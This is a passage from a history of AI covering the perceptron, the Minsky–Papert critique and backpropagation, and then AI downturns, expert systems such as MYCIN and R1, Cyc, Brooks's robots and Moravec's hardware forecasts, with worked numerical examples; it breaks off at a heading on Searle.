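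A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The learning rule, which Rosenblatt published in 1960, changes the weights only after a wrong answer. If the unit stayed off when it should have fired, the rule adds a small fixed amount to the weight of every active connection. If the unit fired when it should have stayed off, the rule subtracts that amount.

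Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5, and a step size of 0.2. A picture turns on inputs 1 and 3, and the unit should output 1. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. The rule raises the two active weights to 0.4 and 0.3 and leaves the −0.4 unchanged because input 2 was off. It also lowers the threshold to 0.3, which makes an output of 1 easier to reach. The same picture now has a total of 0.7, so the unit outputs 1. Another picture turns on inputs 2 and 3 and should produce 0. Its total is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, which is below the threshold, so the unit correctly outputs 0 and the rule changes nothing.

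Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the adjustable weights gets every example right, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections, wherever it starts. Minsky later said he hadn't believed this at first. The theorem does not apply when no setting gets every example right.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford independently developed a similar rule in the same year. Their rule uses the weighted total before the threshold turns it into a 0 or a 1, and makes a bigger correction when the total is further from the target.

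### What the Navy said and what Rosenblatt said

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which was funding the project, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. The simulation received 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or right of its field of view, and identified the correct side 97 times. Olazaran points out that this required little, because the perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina. It could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared on either side.

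The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer and expected it to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a blog history of the perceptron, Rosenblatt himself said that self-reproducing, conscious perceptrons were possible in principle, which is a much weaker claim and includes no date.

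He was less careful about nearer goals. A second Times article, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates to 13 July, had the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". According to the article, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and said that recognising print, handwriting and spoken commands was within reach. He said instant translation of speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

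Other newspapers went further than the Navy or Rosenblatt. One in Tulsa announced a "Frankenstein Monster", and Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Rosenblatt was partly to blame. In his laboratory's own magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine", meaning one that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The learning rule he published two years later, however, needs someone to supply the right answers. In 1959 he called the perceptron the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

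The Navy had its own reason to welcome the attention. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for its funding of the perceptron, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases to keep public support.

By 1962 Rosenblatt sounded quite different. He wrote that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model", not an invention for recognising patterns, and he listed fifteen unsolved problems (Rosenblatt, 1962). He was most pessimistic about telling a figure from its background and about recognising relations, such as one shape being inside another.

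### Exclusive-or

The simplest task that defeats a single threshold unit is exclusive-or. There are two inputs, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could do this. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it stays off, so 0 < θ.
- With only input 1 on, it fires, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only input 2 on, it fires, so w₂ ≥ θ.
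- With both inputs on, it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the conditions for the single inputs gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold meets all the conditions, so training cannot help. The unit only adds its weighted inputs, so if either input alone is enough to make it fire, both together must be enough too.

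A hidden layer with just one unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
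| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers knew all this well before 1969. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that uses exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins wrote that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

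### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

The machines that Minsky and Papert (1969) studied in *Perceptrons* can compute exclusive-or, although people often credit them with the exclusive-or proof. Their perceptron first computes a set of simple yes-or-no features of a picture and then takes a weighted vote. One allowed feature is "both of these points are on", which is what the hidden unit in the table computes. Minsky and Papert wanted to know how much of the picture a feature would have to cover as the problem grew. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of points that any one of its features depends on.

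Exclusive-or is the two-point case of parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its features depends on every point in the retina. The course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* summarizes the theorem: parity on n points has order n.

Suppose a perceptron computes parity and none of its features depends on more than k points. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so you can shuffle the retina in every possible way, average all the resulting perceptrons, and still have one that works. Its total now depends only on m, the number of lit points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k, because the number of ways to pick j points from m is a polynomial of degree j. The total has to be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and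 so on up to n, the number of points on the retina. It therefore crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can do so at most k times, so k must be at least n.

They also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. They first limited each feature to a small region of the picture. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins it up, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. No feature covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the vote whether or not the other has happened. This is exclusive-or again, and the same four inequalities rule it out. If the limit is instead on the number of points each feature can depend on, a retina of 100 by 100 (with opposite edges joined) needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

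Minsky and Papert also criticized the convergence theorem. A real machine has only finitely many weight settings, so it could find the right one by trying them all. A guarantee that learning will eventually succeed is therefore of little use without an estimate of how long it will take. For some patterns, they found that the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, could test connectedness step by step with very little memory.

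David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see parity either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* has two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell which is which by looking. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of perception but a weaker one of it as a route to general AI, because a person can also count the dots or trace the line with a finger, and a single-layer perceptron can't do anything similar.

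Block also objected that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Rosenblatt's group had always meant to move on to networks with several layers and with feedback. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to networks with several trainable layers. They offered this as a conjecture, reporting "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". In the same passage they said that explaining or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

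O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh, since the sentence invites others to refute it, but the rest of the book is less tentative. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert dismiss most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and admit to a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception. Oddly, they also defend the enthusiasts of earlier years, judging that the solemn experts who had complained about exaggerated claims were on balance "much more in the wrong".

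### How a limited result closed the subject

Most of the people who could have answered the book had already left the field. Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years looking for a way to train more than one layer. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", Widrow told Olazaran, and by the mid-1960s they were applying their learning rule to antennas instead. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, had the same problem and was running out of money. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, and built the robot Shakey.

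Rosenblatt carried on, and planned a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. But he could not get the money for a large machine, and he died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Minsky and Papert both said that competition for funds was one of their motives for writing *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" that didn't seem to be going anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of the drive came from seeing funds and effort wasted on connectionist applications. He retold the episode as a version of Snow White in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, live happily until the rich Lord DARPA appears,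 named after the Pentagon's research agency (earlier ARPA). The artificial sister wants his money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen she sends to kill her rival.

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out, because he wasn't offering a large practical payoff. So the book can't have caused the original shortage, but it probably made the shortage harder to end. A researcher who arrived at Cornell in 1969 recalled in Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015) that colleagues were "in a funk about the apparent death" of neural networks, and that funding agencies were reluctant to continue after such severe criticism.

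Olazaran draws on the sociology of science to explain the outcome. On this view, evidence alone never forces a scientific dispute to end, because a determined opponent can always question how to interpret it. A dispute ends when one side gathers more support than the other can match. The symbolic camp had ARPA, a run of working programs, and close ties to digital computers, which were improving quickly, while the perceptron camp had Block's review. Nobody was in a position to reply effectively, so a theorem about one trainable layer came to be treated as a verdict on all neural networks. In 1976, Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific rival theories as evidence for their own.

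Minsky and Papert gave different accounts of how their book *Perceptrons* affected the field. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that the field had wrongly taken the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", and that more than half of it reported findings favourable to perceptrons.

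Olazaran goes too far in holding that the critics' case was no more rational than the defenders'. The theorems are true regardless of who funds the research, and his own interviewees describe a technical problem that able people had worked on for years and could not solve. His account is much more convincing about the leap from single-layer to multilayer networks. Nobody had a proof for multilayer networks, and the only evidence was that several groups had tried and failed. Afterward, according to the social history *Neurons Spike Back*, the symbolic movement "long mocked and ostracized" connectionist methods.

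### Backpropagation

The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. Others had found it earlier, including Paul Werbos, who described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

Threshold units were a large part of the obstacle. Nudging a weight that leads into a hidden threshold unit usually doesn't change the output until, at some point, the output flips. This gives the program no way to determine which way to move the weight. Minsky had pointed out this weakness of hill-climbing in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Backpropagation replaces the step with a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so a unit's output rises gradually with its total input. Every small change in a weight then makes a small change in the error, and calculus gives the size and direction of that change.

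Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the target is 1, an error of 0.4. The usual S-shaped curve has a slope of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at that output, so the unit's error signal is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds into it through a weight of 3. The hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's signal times that weight times the hidden unit's own slope, or 0.096 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.072. This is positive, so the hidden unit should have been more active, and the program raises the weights from its active inputs in proportion. If the connecting weight had been −3, the signal would have been −0.072 and the program would have lowered those weights. With more layers, the program repeats this calculation backwards through the network to get a correction for every weight.

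Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used backpropagation to train networks with hidden units on exclusive-or and small cases of parity. The method had no convergence theorem, and it can stall at a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. So Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that the perceptron's convergence guarantee would extend to more layers. But they were wrong to conclude that adding layers would be sterile, because in practice multilayer networks could learn a great deal without the guarantee.

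### The 2012 result and the case for persistence

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when other learning methods often did as well with less trouble. The lasting revival came in 2012, at an annual competition based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network with eight trained layers and about 60 million weights. They trained it by backpropagation on about 1.2 million pictures from a thousand categories. With five guesses allowed per test picture, their best entry missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years, and language researchers followed.

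The episode shows that an approach can fail for decades because it lacks things that neither its critics nor its supporters can foresee, so a field takes a risk when it stops funding one altogether because of an intuition. It is weaker evidence that researchers should stick with an unfashionable approach, since people tell this story because the approach won. Other unfashionable methods had loyal supporters too, and hardly anyone writes the history of the ones that led nowhere.

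Staying with the perceptron of 1965 would not have been enough either. The Toronto network depended on a training method that Rosenblatt didn't have, on far more labelled pictures than anyone could have collected in his day, and on fast digital chips. At the Mark I's density, its 60 million weights would have filled more than 100,000 rooms. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that special hardware for perceptrons and backpropagation would have been possible twenty years earlier but probably unaffordable. More money after 1969 might well have brought backpropagation forward by some years, but it is much less likely to have brought the 2012 result forward by as much.

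The people who gave up also did useful work. The rule Widrow and Hoff devised for neural networks went into modems and equipment that removes echoes from long-distance calls, and Hoff is widely credited with inventing the microprocessor.

Rosenblatt's camp was also far better at choosing a method than at judging how long it would take. The ImageNet result came 54 years after he wrote that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings.

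## From general problem solvers to expert systems, 1966–2000

The symbolic camp won the argument over neural networks, but its own general-purpose programs, such as the General Problem Solver, could solve puzzles and do very little else. During the 1970s most of the field gave up on general methods and turned to programs built on specialist knowledge, some of which made money. A few researchers still aimed for general AI, but they disagreed completely about how to reach it.

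### Combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program solves problems by trying out sequences of steps and has three choices at each step. There are 3 possible sequences of one step, 9 of two steps, 27 of three steps, and 3^d of d steps. This is how long a computer would take to check them all at a million sequences a second:

| Steps | Sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
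| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |
| 40 | 12 billion billion | 385,000 years |

Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help little, because a machine a thousand times as fast can search only about six steps deeper in the same time (3^6 is 729). Good heuristics help much more. If they cut the average number of choices at each step from 3 to 1.5, the 40-step search takes 11 seconds. But heuristics that good require detailed knowledge of the particular problem, so a program that relies on them is no longer very general.

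James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, thought that failing to recognise this combinatorial explosion was the one general cause of the field's disappointments. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) sets out his case along with several replies. He had in mind the facts a program knows as well as the steps it considers. A program that has to consider how facts bear on one another faces 120 possible groups of three if it has ten facts, and about 166 million if it has a thousand.

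Researchers could therefore learn little about larger problems from success in a toy world, a tiny artificial setting with a few objects in it. The most admired toy-world program was Terry Winograd's, finished at MIT around 1970. It held a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, stacked them on request, and asked what the user meant when a command was ambiguous. Lighthill thought it brilliant, but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks. The program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems about the table because there was so little on it. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat the same methods in any much wider world, and nobody managed to extend them to one.

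### Two official verdicts

Machine translation had followed the same pattern a few years earlier. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later the US government was still funding this research but had received no useful translations from it. The agencies concerned asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce, the Bell Labs sceptic who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait.

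ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It printed the output of four systems on the same Russian article about space biology. One translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" almost literally, as "maritime piglets". Two others offered "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because the Russian *luk* means both and the programs had no way to rule out the weapon. In one test, people who read raw machine output in physics worked 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When the Georgetown project had people correct the machine output in 1962, the process took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

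The committee called the early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging" because the 1954 sentences were more readable than anything the newer systems produced. Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that it was unfair to compare a small system built for a fixed set of sentences with general systems working on unprepared text, some of them still experimental. The comparison was unfair to the later systems, but the committee was right to warn that demonstrations can mislead.

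ALPAC also found no shortage of human translators, so its case against further spending was partly economic. It recommended money for translators' aids, and Pierce separately asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on language and computers. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Some projects had ended before the committee reported, but one at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and another at the University of Texas until 1975, so Russell and Norvig slightly overstate the effect when they write that the government cancelled all funding. Nelson (1967), writing in Science soon after the report, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation, including the CIA.

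Lighthill's verdict was broader, because Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of the whole field. After two months of reading and asking questions, he reported respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He most harshly criticised the work meant to connect them, mainly robots and general problem-solving programs. A general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", seemed to him as remote as ever. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that this connecting work had a clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two areas could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and cited no specific papers.

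Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He sided with those who thought that general systems able to learn and to manage a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before 2000, and they were right. But he also called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s neural networks were reading the amounts on millions of American cheques. Because of his report, funders lost confidence in British AI for almost a decade. Russell and Norvig write that the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

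Historians don't agree on when this first downturn began, or even whether it was general. Muehlhauser compares several accounts, some of which date it to about 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared and the Pentagon's research agency cut its spending on AI. Russell and Norvig start their "dose of reality" in 1966, with ALPAC. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the robot Shakey, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, later a designer of parallel computers, remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974, and recalled that the problems looked harder a few years later. Translation researchers, British academics and American laboratories evidently had different downturns. The histories do agree that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to be wary of promising general AI.

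### Rules from experts

Lighthill had praised one program, Stanford's DENDRAL, with little reservation. DENDRAL worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and it did well because its builders had put in a great deal of detailed chemistry. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build it, and his colleagues concluded that specialist knowledge matters more than clever general reasoning. An expert system is a program built on that principle. It has a large set of if-then rules, which programmers collect by questioning specialists, and a fairly simple procedure for applying them.

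MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics. These are three of its rules, slightly shortened:

- If the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain stain) and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.
- If the organism is bacteroides, then recommend clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) or carbenicillin (0.27).
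- If the patient has meningitis, then clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs are definitely unsuitable (1).

The program works backwards from its goal, as the Logic Theorist did. To recommend a drug, it needs the identity of the organism, so it searches for rules that conclude what the organism is. The first rule requires the organism's shape, stain result and response to oxygen. If no other rule supplies these, the program prompts the doctor for them. Suppose the answers fit the rule and the patient has meningitis. MYCIN then concludes that the organism is probably bacteroides, retrieves the list of five drugs and removes clindamycin and erythromycin, which leaves chloramphenicol at the top.

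The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. If a second rule also pointed to bacteroides with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN would close half the remaining gap to certainty, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that nobody had to link the rules in a fixed tree, so specialists could add and change them fairly freely. The first version had 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. In a blind test published in 1979, outside specialists rated MYCIN's advice on meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's own experts, but hospitals never put the system into routine use.

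The first big commercial success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers ordered VAX computers from a catalogue of 420 parts, and their orders often left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. R1 added the missing parts and drew diagrams that showed technicians where everything went. One of its rules was roughly that if a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type are free, the drive should be connected to both.

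*R1* (McDermott, 1980) shows how a program used knowledge to avoid a combinatorial explosion. On average, three other rules could follow each rule, and a typical order took about 800 steps, so the number of possible sequences had 382 digits. The program hardly searched, because the conditions in its 772 rules were so specific that a step they allowed was nearly always correct. Only one subtask, placing modules on a particular connector, sometimes required it to go back and try again. In a trial in late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 orders and traced the errors to 12 faulty pieces of knowledge, which its builders then corrected.

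Russell and Norvig, quoted by Muehlhauser, estimate that R1 was saving Digital about $40 million a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million. Either figure would have impressed other companies, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

However, the rules needed constant maintenance. Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that the system arrived with about 750 rules and grew to 2,500 within a few years because the company kept introducing new products. Digital's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain it themselves, and Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. This work did not extend R1 to any task other than configuring computers.

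### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan's government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The earlier generations had been based on valves, transistors and two generations of chips. The plan was to replace ordinary arithmetic machines with ones that used many processors at once to carry out logical inferences directly. By the early 1990s the new machines were to make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, while the best machines at the time of the announcement managed perhaps a hundred thousand. The plan also included computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

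Other governments were alarmed. American companies formed a research consortium called MCC, the Pentagon started a Strategic Computing programme whose goals included self-driving vehicles, and Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding AI had lost after the Lighthill report.

The Japanese project spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, and wound down after 1992. It trained many researchers, produced working parallel machines, and developed a logic-based language for programming them. But ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that hardly anyone wanted special hardware for logic, and the ministry in charge gave the software away. The project did not reach its goals for conversation and translation. Its designers had repeated one of the founders' mistakes by assuming that faster inference would make language understanding achievable. Victor Yngve of MIT had already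 told Pierce's committee that good translation would have to wait until a machine could "understand" the text, and that nobody could say how soon that would be.

### Did the 1980s repeat the 1960s?

Muehlhauser thinks AI in the 1980s was about useful, narrow products. He therefore considers it mostly wrong to say, as people often do, that researchers repeated the 1960s failure by again promising human-level machines and not delivering them.

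His best evidence is how few forecasts of general AI there were. The collection he examined has only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three are based on trends in computing power and have little to do with expert systems. The collectors may have missed some, but a boom built on the promise of general AI should have produced more. The historian Daniel Crevier remembered thinking at the time that broad AI "might still be many years away" while programs that captured one expert's decisions seemed close. Even the press was fairly sober. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough to "genuine intelligence", but most of it was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work.

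Experts also worried about the hype while it was still growing. At the field's American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a session on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Drew McDermott described a worst case five years off, which some people were calling the "AI Winter". The Pentagon's vehicles would not move, the Fifth Generation would fail, every start-up would go out of business, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He didn't think this likely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could do what he wanted in ten years, and admitted that he hadn't done it and might not in fifty. When someone in the audience asked which expert systems besides R1 had succeeded in practice, John McDermott named several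 but didn't know how much they were used or how much money they saved.

John McDermott's remarks were also the panel's strongest evidence for Muehlhauser's view. He had met people with science-fiction ideas about computers, but when he asked how a program might help in their own work, none expected it to replace them in a week or two, and his plans were often more ambitious than theirs.

Other evidence, some of it from the same session, points the other way. A property developer with a doctorate in biology had told Schank that he wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems. He thought they contained everything a person knows and were "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the man replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are." Balakrishnan Chandrasekaran of Ohio State recalled that only five years earlier AI people had still been talking about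 cloning the human mind. The Fifth Generation project was also far from a narrow commercial product.

Muehlhauser seems right about most researchers and corporate buyers, but less so about governments and some investors. That affects how much the 1980s should count against later forecasts. People overestimated what expert systems would earn, but few experts said they expected general AI soon, so the decade is only weak evidence that experts had again expected it.

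The AI winter still came, though it was milder than the worst case. The market for computers designed for AI programs began to collapse in 1987, and many expert-system companies failed. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalled that in 1993 to 1995 the euphoria was over and the worry about a winter continued.

### Common sense by hand

Expert systems failed outside the area their rules covered. Douglas Lenat liked to describe a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, given the facts about his rusty old car, concluded that the car had measles. Nobody had given the program a rule that cars don't get measles, because doctors don't need one.

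Lenat's remedy was to write down all the common-sense knowledge that people usually leave unstated. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc at MCC, a consortium that American companies had formed in response to competition from Japan. His staff entered facts and rules such as that a person can't be in two places at once, that dead people stay dead, and that a glass of water should be carried the right way up. Many common-sense statements hold only in some settings, so they later divided the knowledge into contexts. Cyc could then include the statement that vampires don't exist in one context and the statement that they drink blood in another, without contradiction.

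In a 1994 demonstration, someone asked Cyc for a picture of a person relaxing, and it returned an image of three men in beachwear with surfboards. No caption mentioned relaxing, so Cyc had found the picture through a chain of rules about what people do and why. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who watched the demonstration, had brought a long list of everyday questions. He left thinking Cyc was much further from answering them than he had expected.

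In 1986 Lenat made an unusually specific forecast that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that by around the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough common sense to read ordinary text and would then learn most of the rest for itself. Reading never replaced manual entry as its main source of knowledge. By the late 2010s, after well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held about 25 million rules and facts. This was a hundred times the number of rules Lenat had estimated, though the two counts may not cover quite the same things. Cyc's owner sold it for specialised uses, in medicine for example, but it did not become general AI.

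Lenat was right that expert systems failed for lack of common sense, but he thought people had to write that knowledge down in logic before a machine could learn by reading. Language models later acquired a good deal of it from text without this step.

### Insects first

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that knowledge in symbols was the wrong place to start. Shakey, the mobile robot of around 1970, had built up a description of the room, made a plan and then carried it out, and it was painfully slow. From 1986 Brooks built robots with no central description of anything. They had layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors:

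1. The lowest layer moves the robot away from anything too close.
2. The next makes it wander about when nothing is in the way.
3. A third picks out distant places and heads for them.

Each layer runs all the time, and a higher layer can override the signals of the layers below it. If the third layer fails, the robot still wanders without hitting the furniture. Genghis, a six-legged robot from 1989, used this design to walk over rough ground, though no part of its program contained a map or a plan for walking.

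Brooks based his route to general AI on evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only a few hundred million more to get to people. People have had writing for only about five thousand years. He concluded that moving about and staying alive must be the hard part, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a machine could do both. I. J. Good had made a similar argument in 1962, using small lizards as his example. But the time evolution took to produce an ability may be a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it. Arithmetic came very late in evolution, yet a pocket calculator can do it. Language models have since learned to write essays and computer programs without first learning to move about and stay alive.

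Brooks (1988) wrote in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that expert systems had entered their bust and that neural networks would be the next fashion. He doubted that there was any single key to intelligence. He saw it as a vast collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to work out one at a time, and he gave no date for general AI. To show how silly the last boom in neural networks had been, he wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963. When he looked up the paper 37 years later, he found that the professor, Bernard Widrow, had only described a computer that people would teach "with the language of men" instead of programming it. Brooks admitted that he had himself exaggerated Widrow's claim.

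Rodney Brooks's own approach worked best in simple robots, such as the insect-like ones he built first. In the 1990s he began work on Cog, a humanoid upper body that was supposed to learn as a child does. Cog learned to reach for objects and follow faces, but never came near a child's understanding. iRobot, the company he co-founded, used simple layered behaviour in the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which sold in the millions.

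### Waiting for the hardware

Hans Moravec's optimism was more specific about dates. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on a camera-guided cart that needed about five hours to cross a room full of chairs because the computer was so slow to process each image. He came to believe that AI lacked computing power more than ideas, and that one could estimate when computers would be powerful enough.

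He began with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job he thought he understood best, and set out the calculation most clearly in a paper of 1998:

- The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
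- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina, which nobody knew. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had put the figure ten times lower, at 10 trillion. He expected that much power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates imply that the price of computing halves about every eighteen months. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only five years.

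These hardware forecasts were good, and even a little cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that did 10 trillion calculations a second for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could match that speed. But the 2003 supercomputer was no closer to thinking than earlier ones, because nobody had a program that would make it think. Moravec had assumed that software would keep up. In a 1979 magazine essay he supposed that machines as capable as people might begin to appear within ten years. By 1998 he expected cheap hardware with the necessary power in the 2020s.

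In the same paper he argued that AI had moved slowly in part because, from about 1970 to 1990, researchers used progress in electronics to buy cheaper computers for more people, so the typical AI program still ran at around a million instructions a second. This is a fair excuse for robots that had to see, but a poor one for programs like the General Problem Solver, since even a thousandfold increase in speed would have taken a blind search only about six steps further. Extra computing power was far more useful to a method that could use it to learn.

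## Searle's argument against strong AI and the later uses of the term

Moravec took it for granted that a fast enough computer with the right program would have a mind. The philosopher John Searle had attacked that assumption in 1980, in the paper that gave "strong AI" its name. Most people who forecast "strong AI" today mean something else by the term, and Searle's argument doesn't affect the dates they predict.

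### The claims Searle answered

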